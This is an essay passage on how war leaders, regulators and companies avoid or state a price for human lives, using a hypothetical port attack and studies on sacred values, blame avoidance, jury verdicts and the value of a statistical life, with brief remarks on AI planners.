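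Tanner and Medin, in *Protected Values*, questioned whether protected values are mainly prohibitions. They gave 78 students four environmental problems, each with a choice between acting and doing nothing. One option had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. The students with the most protected values chose to act in 66 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for those with the fewest. Students who chose to act cited a duty to do so in 37 percent of cases, while those who chose to do nothing cited a prohibition on causing harm in 13 percent.

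The wording of the problems also had less effect on students with many protected values, who mostly chose to act whether the problems described what would be saved or what would be lost. When the problems described what would be saved, students with few protected values chose to act 69 percent of the time if the result was certain and 13 percent if it was a gamble. When the same results were described as losses, they chose to act 31 percent of the time if the result was certain and 69 percent if it was a gamble.

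But Tanner and Medin defined a protected value as the view that people should take an action however small its benefits, so they picked out students who believed in duties to act. Baron and Ritov, in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that such absolute duties are fairly rare because they could create infinite obligations. A government can fully obey a rule against shelling hospitals by never firing a shot, but a duty to rescue every captured soldier could use up its whole army. Governments that announce such a duty presumably limit what they will do to fulfil it.

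### Money and symbols in violent conflict

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake. Ginges and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with Palestinians and Israelis on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Offering material incentives for a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition decreased when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

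Someone who gives a protected value infinite weight should be equally unmoved by a small payment and a large one, while someone who gives it a high but finite weight should become at least slightly less opposed as the payment grows. If adding money increases opposition instead, people must object partly to the offer itself, perhaps because it implies that they can be bought.

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod drew on random surveys of three publics involved in the conflict and compared the responses with those of leaders they interviewed. They argue that disputes over sacred values are much harder to resolve than others, but that reframing the values can help. The 2025 review *What Sustains Wars* quotes at length two political figures from whose statements it would be hard to infer what they would accept in exchange. Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, said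 in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel. Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister, said in a speech in Paris that there was no Palestinian nation.

The review warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but grants that practical calculation may also play a large part in conflicts between groups. Calculation seems to matter a good deal among ordinary citizens. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* measured how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The deals they liked best brought tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. They generally preferred these to deals built around an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

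This suggests that a population can contain many people who talk in absolutes but still prefer some packages of concessions to others. It doesn't refute Ginges and colleagues, because freedom of movement is a different kind of offer from cash for giving up a claim, and the popular deals also had symbolic parts, such as recognising Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. A war cabinet might be closer to the committed fighters or to the ordinary citizens, and we can't tell which from these studies.

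### What "no price" can mean

Suppose the leader has said that no amount of money is worth a life, and the staff apply this to the port. The fast plan costs $2 billion with 300 expected deaths, and the slow plan costs $5 billion with 200. Suppose also that in the slow plan troops stop food from entering the town, and the 200 deaths include civilians who die as a result. The leader's statement could mean at least four things.

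Protected values could express an infinite weight on lives. The port formula then couldn't distinguish 300 deaths from 200, since both would come to an infinite loss. The staff would have to compare deaths first and consider cost only when the deaths were equal, so they would choose the slow plan whatever it cost.

The leader may instead have a rule against certain acts. If the rule forbids starving civilians, it rules out the slow plan and leaves the fast one, even though 100 more people are likely to die under the fast plan. If it forbids something that neither plan involves, it doesn't help the staff choose. The staff also can't tell from the rule why the leader holds it. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, notes that even someone who judges only by outcomes may do better by following a simple rule, such as not killing non-combatants, even when breaking it seems best.

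A leader who says a life has "no price" could also be exaggerating a very high finite weight, say $100 million per death. The fast plan then has a total loss of $32 billion and the slow plan $25 billion, so the leader prefers the slow plan. If the slow plan cost $15 billion, its total loss would be $35 billion and the leader would switch to the fast one.

Or the leader may be telling soldiers and voters what kind of nation they belong to. That message alone doesn't rank the plans. The leader might accept either plan as long as nobody mentions the savings, but reject the fast one once an aide recommends it because it is $3 billion cheaper.

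| Meaning of "no price" | If the slow plan costs $5 billion | If the slow plan costs $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite weight on deaths | Slow plan | Slow plan |
| Rule against starving civilians | Fast plan | Fast plan |
| Weight of $100 million per death | Slow plan | Fast plan |
| Statement of identity | Depends on how the staff present it | Depends on how the staff present it |

The staff can't tell from a single choice which of these the leader meant. A leader who picks the slow plan at $5 billion could have an infinite weight or a high finite one, and the staff would have to raise the price to find out. If the leader still picks it at $15 billion, the weight could be infinite or just above $130 million. If the leader was making a statement of identity, the test itself could change the result, because the leader would hear the staff haggling over lives.

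## How leaders avoid naming a price, and what candour costs them

The port staff could keep raising the cost of the slow plan until the leader gave up on it, but a practised politician would see where the questions were heading. According to Fiske and Tetlock, when scarce money forces people in office to trade something sacred for something ordinary, they keep the two sides of the trade apart, obscure it, pass it to someone else or put it off. Fiske and Tetlock think honest reasoning that makes the trade transparent is "likely to be the least effective strategy" for escaping blame.

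### Ways of avoiding the question

Most people keep the two sides of a trade apart out of habit, as they do when splitting their time between work and family. A government can set up a similar routine. The port leader could hear the generals' casualty estimates on Tuesday and the finance ministry's cost estimates on Thursday. As long as no meeting covered both, nobody would have to divide one by the other.

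Obscuring a trade takes more effort. Little-known committees decide how much to spend on safer cars and workplaces, and they seldom say publicly how they weighed lives against money. When officials have to explain themselves, they appeal to values that everyone shares. Fiske and Tetlock give as an example the line that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, "would never put a price tag on life". They think decision-makers do accept some deaths at work to spare businesses the cost of regulation. The port leader's remark that every life matters is just as hard to disagree with, and is compatible with both plans.

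Fiske and Tetlock's military example of handing a decision to someone else is the closure of American bases. Elected representatives find it very hard to impose a large loss on one district, even when the whole country gains, so Congress created a special commission to choose which bases to close. That trade didn't involve deaths, but a war leader can hand off a decision about lives in much the same way, by ordering a field commander to take the port "at acceptable cost". The commander then has to guess what is acceptable, and may be blamed for guessing wrong.

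A leader can also ask for another study. Fiske and Tetlock describe a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants played drug regulators deciding about Carozile, an anti-clotting drug. Depending on the version, the drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill none, 100 or 300. Some participants decided anonymously, and others had to answer for their decision in public. When the drug was still banned and would kill some people while saving more, the publicly accountable participants became much keener to postpone the decision for a year, the longest delay allowed, even though the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of a safer drug appearing in that time. They were also eager to refer the case to an invented Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis.

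Anonymous participants weighed the same deaths, so fear of blame probably explains the eagerness to postpone better than the difficulty of the choice does. The experiment only set lives against lives, though, and a leader who had to trade lives for money in public would presumably have even more reason to wait.

These tactics work until somebody exposes the trade, which opposition politicians have good reason to do. They don't have to divide up the budget, so they can accuse the government of trading "blood for oil" without saying what they would have done. The people who lose from a decision also tend to complain more loudly than the winners applaud. Fiske and Tetlock think an opposition holds back mainly when it has made similar trades recently or expects to make them soon. Parties that alternate in power may reach an unspoken agreement to leave such decisions to agencies and courts, where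 few voters look, but a party with no prospect of governing has no reason to join it.

### Describing the trade differently

Once a trade is public, a leader can still try to change how people see it by describing it as routine or tragic. Tetlock found that this often works, and he calls moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) quotes an example from the Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer that makes a trade of this kind look routine. Breyer asks whether a country should adopt a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years. That comes to $250 million per life, and a politician who opposed the regulation would be refusing to save 400 people because of the cost. Breyer then restates the question as a choice between cars. People who valued safety at $250 million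 per life would each pay an extra $48,077 for a car that cut their risk of death by 5 percent. Few people would pay that much or feel ashamed of choosing the cheaper car.

But car buyers pay for their own safety. At the port, taxpayers would save the $3 billion while soldiers and civilians ran the extra risk. A minister who compared the fast plan to a cheaper car would leave out this difference, which is what people have most reason to object to.

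To make the trade look tragic, the minister would need to show that the money could also save lives. Suppose the $3 billion could pay for hospitals that would save 150 people. The choice would then be between two groups of people. Participants in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues thought better of a hospital director who agonised over which of two boys to save than of one who chose quickly. The minister's description is honest if the government would build the hospitals. If it would spend the money on a tax cut instead, the minister is disguising a trade of lives against money.

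Something similar may happen with weapons that armies consider taboo. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo against a weapon can lose its hold on individuals when international and national norms conflict. His case is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War. A commander with only the taboo to consider may never think of using the weapon. If the same commander comes to believe that respecting the taboo will lead to soldiers' deaths, two sacred values conflict, and a decent person might agonise over whether to use it.

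An AI planner that writes its own summaries would have to choose between such descriptions. It could write that the fast plan saves $3 billion, or that it frees $3 billion for hospitals. The figure is the same, but a leader might reject the plan after reading the first version and approve it after reading the second.

### Politicians who explain their reasoning

Fiske and Tetlock's case against candour rested mostly on examples. The drug experiment measured how people avoid blame, but not whether the public would have blamed them. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises a later study in which Tetlock tested how voters react, using arguments about abortion. He sorted students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups, then showed them politicians who defended a position in different ways. Some denied that the issue involved a trade-off. Some admitted the trade-off and said they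 were unsure of the right answer. Others called the issue highly complex, accepted that people on both sides had legitimate feelings, and gave philosophical reasons for leaning one way.

The more complex a politician's reasoning was, the less their own side trusted and respected them, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. The other side gave them little credit for taking its view seriously. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred politicians who reasoned like this. On this evidence, a leader who explained the port decision fully would annoy supporters, fail to win over opponents and please the voters who were already torn. How much support the leader would lose depends on how many voters are torn, and early in a popular war there may be few.

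### What leaders said in 2020

In 2020 leaders had to discuss such trades in public, because governments were closing schools and businesses to slow COVID-19. President Donald Trump argued that "we cannot let the cure be worse than the problem itself". Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, suggested that older people might accept a greater risk of dying to protect the economy for their grandchildren. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, report that both men provoked widespread outrage. The public also intensely criticised leaders in Italy who suggested giving scarce ventilators to younger, healthier patients first.

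Neither American put a figure on a life in these remarks. Trump's sentence doesn't mention deaths, and Patrick presented the sacrifice as a gift from grandparents to grandchildren, so vagueness and a kinder description don't always prevent public outrage. Both men already had many opponents, though, and we can't tell from the outrage how many people changed their minds about them.

Everett and colleagues tested the reaction more carefully with 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020. Three of their dilemmas involved harming some people to benefit a larger number: whether to consider reopening the economy, whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, and whether to make everyone carry a contact-tracing device. Participants read a leader's argument for one side. On reopening, one leader argued that preventing COVID deaths "isn't all that matters" and that long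 restrictions would do far more damage to well-being overall. Another said leaders cannot sacrifice the most vulnerable in pursuit of the greater good. Participants then rated how trustworthy the leader was and how likely they would be to trust the leader's advice on other issues.

Leaders who endorsed harm for the greater good averaged 3.35 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.95 for leaders who rejected it. In another task, participants voted for either a leader who had endorsed harm in a dilemma or one who had rejected it. The winner would look after a group's donation to UNICEF and could keep some of the money. Overall, 28 percent voted for the leader who had endorsed harm, and the share ranged from about 15 to 40 percent across the three dilemmas.

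Participants accepted some kinds of calculation. In two further dilemmas, a country had to choose between keeping scarce medicine and protective equipment for its own citizens and sending them wherever they would do the most good. This time, people trusted the leader who wanted to do the most good more than the one who put citizens first (4.51 against 3.98). That leader also won 60 percent of the votes, although this lead disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds and their own views on the policy. Leaders can apparently talk about helping as many people as possible without losing trust, as long as they don't also say whom they would sacrifice.

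The contrast between the two kinds of dilemma appeared in all 22 countries, though it was relatively weak in China and Israel. The main result excludes the nearly half of participants who failed a comprehension check for the voting task, but including them changed little. A more serious problem with applying the study to the port is that its leaders were anonymous and hypothetical. Everett and colleagues also warn that people might react differently in other crises, such as violent conflicts. They suggest that leaders think carefully before giving an opinion on a dilemma they can't resolve through policy, because doing so may make people trust them less on matters they do control. A war leader has to decide about the port, but can choose whether to explain the decision.

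### Carmakers that did the sums

Candour about weighing safety against cost can lead juries to impose higher damages on a company. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the carmaker had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victims, more often when the carmaker had made the comparison. They imposed heavier penalties even when the analysis was as sound as a government regulator's. In his 2015 article, Viscusi says more cautiously that a sound analysis will not by itself shield a company.

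Companies that placed a higher value on safety in their calculations faced larger penalties. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for working out how much it should pay.

MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that nobody should be surprised, because the Ford Pinto had already caused a major controversy when Americans learned that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 safety change to each car.

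In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. In another case, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was riding unbuckled in a Dodge minivan when his mother ran a red light and another car hit them. The rear door opened, and he was thrown out and died. Chrysler had considered a new door latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle, but decided that the existing one posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child and ignore how unlikely the accident was.

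That may be too generous to the company. The family's lawyers said that Chrysler had "coldbloodedly" worked out that fixing the latch would cost more than concealing the defect and fighting the lawsuits. If the jurors believed this, they may have been punishing a cover-up as well as a calculation. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the verdicts are that the analysis itself can count against a company.

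Viscusi thinks that punishments like these taught carmakers to stop writing such analyses. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars over a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. The 315-page report of the investigation the company commissioned mentions no safety studies of the switch or any other part. It describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nodded in favour of a plan knowing that nobody would carry it out, and the "GM salute", in which officials folded their arms and pointed at other people to show whose responsibility a problem was. GM had also told staff to avoid the word "defect".

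Viscusi's evidence that the verdicts caused this culture is circumstantial, and a company with dangerous cars has other reasons to avoid the word "defect". But a government could plausibly develop a similar culture. Leaders who want to keep a price out of the newspapers may end up with staff who no longer estimate civilian deaths, because an estimate can't leak if nobody makes it. An AI planner could make leaders even more nervous, because if it recorded the weight behind each recommendation, an inquiry could find that record years later, as lawyers found the carmakers' memos.

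### A lower price for older people

Government agencies have had similar trouble. American agencies estimate the benefits of a new rule using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, recounts how the Environmental Protection Agency set a lower value for elderly people in 2003 because they had fewer years left to live. Critics attacked this "senior death discount", members of Congress took up the complaint, and the agency backed down.

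Agencies went on using the value of a statistical life after the protest. People may have tolerated a price on life as long as it was the same for everyone, or perhaps most of them only learned of the price because of the discount.

Economists disagreed about what had gone wrong. As Banzhaf recounts, Viscusi criticised Congress for interfering with rational policy. Trudy Cameron blamed the name, because people take "value" to mean a person's worth and "life" to mean a person, whereas economists are measuring what people will pay to reduce small risks. She proposed talking instead about people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks", which would make the trade sound routine. Marion Fourcade argued that the public has every right to join the debate, even if it rejects putting money on lives as demeaning. If she is right, at least some of the protesters understood the policy and disliked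 it, and a better name might only have delayed the argument.

### The trade, the number or the coldness

It is hard to tell whether the voters and jurors in these cases were punishing the trade itself, the number, or the coldness of saying it aloud.

Some people object to a trade whatever safeguards come with it. In another Tetlock study described in *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90 percent of people opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Many worried that the rich would get all the organs and babies, or that the poor would sell out of desperation. Sixty percent of people still objected when Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every other method had failed. About a third of the opponents therefore had practical worries that these conditions resolved, while the rest either objected to the trade itself or had worries that the conditions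 didn't address.

Leaders can lose trust without naming a number, as those in the pandemic experiment did. Naming one may still make things worse. Viscusi found that jurors penalised a carmaker more when it put a higher price on a life, which suggests they weren't objecting only that the price was too low. But the jurors had to choose a sum of money, and seeing a large figure may have raised that sum without making them any angrier. Voters don't have to set a fine, so a generous figure might not hurt a politician in the same way.

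There is some evidence that people also react to how a decision is made and presented. In the hospital story, readers thought worse of the director for hesitating over the money even when he saved the child. Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors' awards varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial. Everett and colleagues think it plausible, but didn't test, that people would punish a woman more than a man for a "cold" decision to sacrifice some people for others, because people expect women to be warmer.

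An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having the leader choose the fast port plan every time. One group of participants would hear no reason for the choice. A second would hear the leader admit that cost played a part, and a third would hear the leader say that the slow plan would have cost $30 million for each life spared. The leader could sound grief-stricken in half the versions and businesslike in the other half.

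The results would help show how much a leader can safely tell a planner. If voters mainly punish leaders for coldness, the leader could admit the trade and express regret. If they mainly punish leaders for giving a number, the leader could say that cost mattered but should leave *w* blank. If they punish leaders for making the trade at all, even a rate given to the staff in confidence is dangerous, because somebody might leak it.

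## Whether leaving the price unstated is justified

Fear of punishment explains why the port leader might keep quiet, but it doesn't justify the silence. A leader could also keep quiet out of respect for the people who may die, to hold a divided cabinet together, to keep the enemy guessing, or because the leader doesn't know the answer yet. The staff need to know which reason applies, because it determines what they may do about the missing rate.

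### Respect for the people who may die

A government that names a price for a life tells people in advance that it will let them die if saving them costs more than that. Some would call this disrespectful even if the government never acted on it. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view of a law about hijacked aircraft.

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's headquarters in Frankfurt. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use as a weapon, if nothing else could avert the danger. Six people challenged the law on the grounds that they often flew. The Federal Constitutional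 Court declared the power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

The ruling concerned both the limits on using the armed forces inside Germany and human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane can't escape, and the court held that the state would treat them as "mere objects" if it shot them down to save others. It didn't matter that they would probably die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. The judges said it was an "entirely preposterous fiction" that passengers consent to this when they board. They agreed that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows, and they never compared the number of people on the ground with the number on board.

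The court ruled that parliament may not authorise killing the passengers in advance, but it expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. A German minister might therefore still face that choice one day. The port leader's position is similar if the leader will choose a plan but will not sign a rule about how many deaths are acceptable.

The ruling doesn't settle the port decision, though. It concerned weighing lives against other lives, not against money, and the court limited it to deployments "outside of a state of war". The court also left the state wide discretion over how to protect people, so a ministry can presumably still compare the costs of different safety measures.

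A critic could reply that leaving the price unstated protects no one, since people will die at the port whether or not the leader names *w*. A leader who refuses to compare the plans may also pick the one worse for the soldiers. A soldier might feel more respected by a government that said it would spend $50 million to spare him than by one that called him priceless and bought cheaper vehicles.

Someone who defends leaving the price unstated can answer that a standing rule, unlike a single decision, will be applied by officials to cases its writers never saw. Germany's pilots' association told the court that information about a hijacking is vague at best, and that a minister might give the order too early. Staff with a stated price might similarly apply it to poor casualty estimates. This is a fair reason not to publish a general rate, but a weaker reason not to compare two particular plans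 carefully.

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on why

Even ministers who don't mind pricing lives may never agree on the price. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that people who disagree about basic values can often agree on what to do if they don't have to settle the values first. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

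Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines relied on past practice. Breyer said the commissioners couldn't work everything out from first principles because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, asking friends to do the same, and seeing whether the lists match.

Suppose the port cabinet has three ministers. One would pay $40 million to spare a life, another would pay $200 million, and the third refuses to name any sum. All three can vote for the slow plan, which costs about $30 million for each life spared. If the leader made them agree on *w* first, they might still be arguing when the time to attack had passed. More discussion might not help. Fiske and Tetlock think there is no higher principle for choosing among the four models of social life when they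 conflict, so a minister who thinks of soldiers as family may have no shared basis for agreement with one who thinks in budgets.

But the ministers in this example have agreed on a plan, while the leader has only said that every life matters. Sunstein points out that agreement on a vague principle leaves the details to "people who were not parties to the agreement". Legislators, for example, have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by telling it to do what is "feasible" or "reasonable". All three ministers could accept that every life matters, and a staff officer or a software company would then have to choose *w*.

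The cabinet can avoid this by voting on actual plans. That works for a few big decisions like the port, and Sunstein was mainly thinking of judges, who decide one case at a time. But a cabinet can't vote on every air strike, and it has to give the people who plan them clearer guidance than a slogan. Deciding case by case also makes inconsistency harder to notice. The same ministers might pay $30 million per life at the port and next month refuse to pay $5 million per life for better body armour.

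### Keeping the rate from the enemy

An enemy who knew the price an attacker puts on civilian lives could use it to protect military targets. Suppose that destroying a missile battery is worth $400 million to the attacker, who counts each civilian death as a loss of $10 million. The attacker will strike if it expects fewer than 40 civilian deaths. An enemy who knows both figures can protect the battery by putting it beside a block of flats where a strike would kill 50 people. If the enemy had to guess, it might choose a building with 20 people in it and lose the battery. The laws of war forbid using civilians as shields, but some armies and armed groups do it anyway.

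Leaving the rate unstated may not keep it secret for long. The enemy can see which targets the attacker strikes and which it leaves alone, and after a few months could make a reasonable guess at the rate. Silence could also put more civilians in danger, because an enemy who isn't sure whether 50 people are enough to deter a strike on the battery might surround it with 200.

The attacker can reply that an enemy watching the strikes doesn't know how much each target was worth to the attacker, so the enemy's guess at the rate will be rough. Whether secrecy saves civilians then depends on how cautious the enemy is, which will vary from war to war. But even if the argument for secrecy succeeds, it only justifies hiding the rate from the enemy. Armies keep the range of their missiles secret, yet they still write it down and tell the officers who need it. An AI planner would need more protection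 than a document, because an enemy who obtained a copy of the planner could give it thousands of invented targets and work out the rate from its answers.

### Finding out what one values

Some leaders have no hidden price for lives. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator setting policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would first rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. That would take a huge inquiry into what people want and "an equally prodigious set of calculations" on how much of each value equals how much of every other. The administrator would then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets. Lindblom's alternative is to pursue a fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, qualify it with a few others, and ignore most other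 values for the time being.

The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* reproduces Lindblom's table comparing the two methods. In the first, people usually clarify their values before they analyse policies, while in the second, choosing values and analysing policies are "closely intertwined". A leader asked for *w* in peacetime might sincerely say $20 million, then read that the slow port plan would starve the town and discover a strong objection that no figure for *w* had captured.

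One difficulty is that what leaders learn depends on which options their staff show them. Bartels and Medin found that people's willingness to accept losses depended on how the researchers asked, and a leader shown two plans may reach a different conclusion than a leader shown five. If leaders learn by fighting, people die in the process. A leader who has already chosen between plans 20 times can no longer claim to be still learning which losses to accept.

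The rate a leader names before seeing any plans also depends on how the question is worded, so naming it early doesn't solve the first problem. Staff can reduce the other problems by showing the leader invented plans before a war and varying the costs and deaths. Computers have made Lindblom's calculations much easier since 1959, but they still need somebody to supply the values.

### Avoiding blame

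Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore find scapegoats, pass decisions to other people, switch to the popular position, or keep awkward questions off the agenda, as a leader does by saying nothing about *w*.

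Leaving the price unstated mainly benefits the leader, which explains the silence better than it justifies it. A defender would have to argue that the public gains too, perhaps because a leader who named a price would lose office to a rival who promised a war without casualties and then ran it badly.

However, any politician could say the same about any secret, and voters can't vote on values that a leader never reveals. The danger may also be smaller than leaders think. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) discusses research suggesting that voters don't systematically punish governments for cutting the welfare state, even though governments go to great lengths to avoid blame for the cuts.

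The avoidance may be why voters don't punish the cuts. If so, leaders are right to fear candour, and we can't learn from the research on welfare how much more they would have to fear in a war. Voters can also judge a war leader by the deaths and the money spent without knowing *w*, but they would learn both too late to influence the plan, and they wouldn't know which alternatives the leader had rejected.

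### What societies hide, and what it costs them

Leaving the price unstated may protect more than the leader's career. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that societies conceal how they decide who lives and who dies because no method respects everything they value. A society must decide how much of a scarce life-saving good to provide, and then who gets it. It can use a market, but markets favour the rich. A lottery treats everyone alike but ignores need. Elected officials would have to say openly whose life matters more. A body like a jury can avoid giving reasons, but then nobody can check its reasoning.

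Calabresi and Bobbitt think that societies cope partly by disguising the choice and partly by changing the method when complaints build up. American military service fits the pattern. Men drafted in the Civil War could hire substitutes. By the twentieth century that practice had ended and local boards decided whom to draft, but during the Vietnam War many people complained that students were avoiding service. The government introduced a lottery in 1969 and moved to an all-volunteer force in 1973, which led to complaints that poorer people were volunteering because they needed the pay. Each change answered the latest objection, but some Americans still had to face the danger.

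Hiding these choices also does harm, because people who lose out can't challenge criteria they can't see. In the 1960s an anonymous committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, and it considered their jobs, families and standing in the community. Many people were appalled when they learned of this. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, which ended the choice between kidney patients but left less money for people with other diseases. Calabresi and Bobbitt count honesty among the values that a society gives up when it hides such choices.

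A government at war could change methods in the same way, moving the decision about acceptable deaths from the cabinet to a field commander and later to software. Each move might quieten critics for a while without saving any soldiers' lives.

### Whether software forces the price into the open

Using software might also make it impossible for leaders to leave the price unstated. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that because people have to make a machine-learning system's objectives explicit, using one may expose trade-offs that politics had kept obscure. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* explains that a person can specify the objective function, and training then adjusts the system to perform better on it.

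Coyle argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that many policies are compromises between people with different aims, and that they work "by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". A government can lend money to struggling businesses without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get the money back, but it has to decide if it wants an algorithm to choose the borrowers.

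Coyle's main example is the algorithm that replaced British school exams during the pandemic. Teachers submitted predicted grades, and the algorithm adjusted them mainly to match each school's earlier results. It marked down thousands of pupils, particularly in state schools in poor areas, and some of the best lost their university places. Small classes were exempt because they had too little data, so many private schools escaped the adjustment. The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation but hadn't said so publicly beforehand. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned it about the consequences. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used the teachers' grades. Its silence about the aim did a good deal of harm, so the example also supports people who want objectives stated openly.

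The port formula is the kind of system that Coyle and Weller describe, because it can't recommend a plan until somebody enters *w*. Another program could find the efficient frontier without *w* and leave the choice among the plans on it to the leader. Somebody would have to tell it what to count, including whether enemy deaths matter, but not how many dollars a death is worth. A program can also follow fixed rules. Coyle mentions a proposal for an algorithm that predicts who will reoffend, subject to a rule that equal proportions of different groups get bail. The rule removes the need for one weight, but somebody has to write it, and it may be as controversial as the weight was.

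Language models weaken the argument further. A leader can be as vague with one as with human staff, saying that every life matters and asking for the better port plan, and still get an answer. Its developers trained it with objective functions, but those generally reward things like predicting text or producing answers that people approve of, and nobody need ever have entered a figure for deaths at a port.

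So software that scores plans by a formula needs a stated price, but not all AI planners do. But a language model that recommends the fast plan has still favoured $3 billion over about 100 lives, and perhaps nobody can say what weight produced the recommendation. Coyle and Weller expected machines to make political choices more visible. A language model could leave those choices as vague as before and make it harder to find out who made them.

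### What each reason lets an adviser do

When a leader won't state a price for lives, an adviser, human or machine, could infer it privately, ask for it in confidence, offer options without mentioning it, or leave the subject alone. Which of these are permissible depends on the leader's reasons for silence.

| Reason for silence | Infer privately | Ask in confidence | Offer options |
|---|---|---|---|
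| Respect for those who may die | No | No | Yes, without a price per life |
| Ministers disagree | No, they share no rate | No, one minister can't answer for all | Yes, to the whole cabinet |
| The enemy could exploit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The leader is still learning | Only as a rough guess | Yes, after several choices | Yes |
| Fear of blame | Yes, if the leader knows | Only if the leader accepts a record | Yes |

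A leader who objects only to publishing a price might tolerate a private estimate. The table is based on the stricter view that making the comparison is itself wrong, in which case the adviser should not estimate a price even privately. If the cabinet is divided, an adviser who averages the ministers' prices invents a policy that none of them supports.

Fear of blame is the most awkward case. An adviser could spare the leader an uncomfortable question by working out a rate from past decisions. But if the leader never hears about it, the adviser has taken over the decision and left the leader free to deny it. Telling the leader makes denial harder, and a leader who wanted to be able to deny everything may not welcome that.

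An adviser often won't know which reason applies, and a cabinet may have several at once. Offering options is the only course consistent with all five reasons. This is simple enough with two port plans, but with 300 the adviser has to choose a few to show the leader, and may need some idea of *w* to do it.

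## Where governments and armed forces do use numbers

An adviser who needs some idea of *w* might look for an official figure before asking the leader. American regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death, air forces limit how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill, and armies pay bereaved families according to a scale. None of these institutions was trying to work out how much a war cabinet should spend to spare a life at a port.

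### The price of a small risk

Regulators mostly use the value of a statistical life, which economists usually calculate from wages. Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan (2013), in *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings*, imagine two jobs that are identical except for their danger. One is completely safe, and the other carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a fatal accident. The safe job pays $80 a year less. If 100,000 workers choose it, they give up $8 million between them, and on average one of them avoids being killed. For each worker, the value is the sum given up divided by the change in risk:

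$80 ÷ 0.00001 = $8,000,000

Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use large wage datasets and control statistically for factors such as education and union membership.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the case for this approach in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), after his student Jack Carlson had made similar estimates for Air Force pilots. Economists had often valued a life by the earnings lost when someone died, which gave a pensioner's life almost no value. Schelling said he was discussing the worth of preventing statistical deaths, not the worth of any particular person. He noticed that people will send money to save one sick little girl but hardly react to a tax decision that slightly raises the number of deaths in hospitals. He suggested asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. Most people can answer that without feeling that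 they have put a price on someone's life, since they make such choices when they buy tyres.

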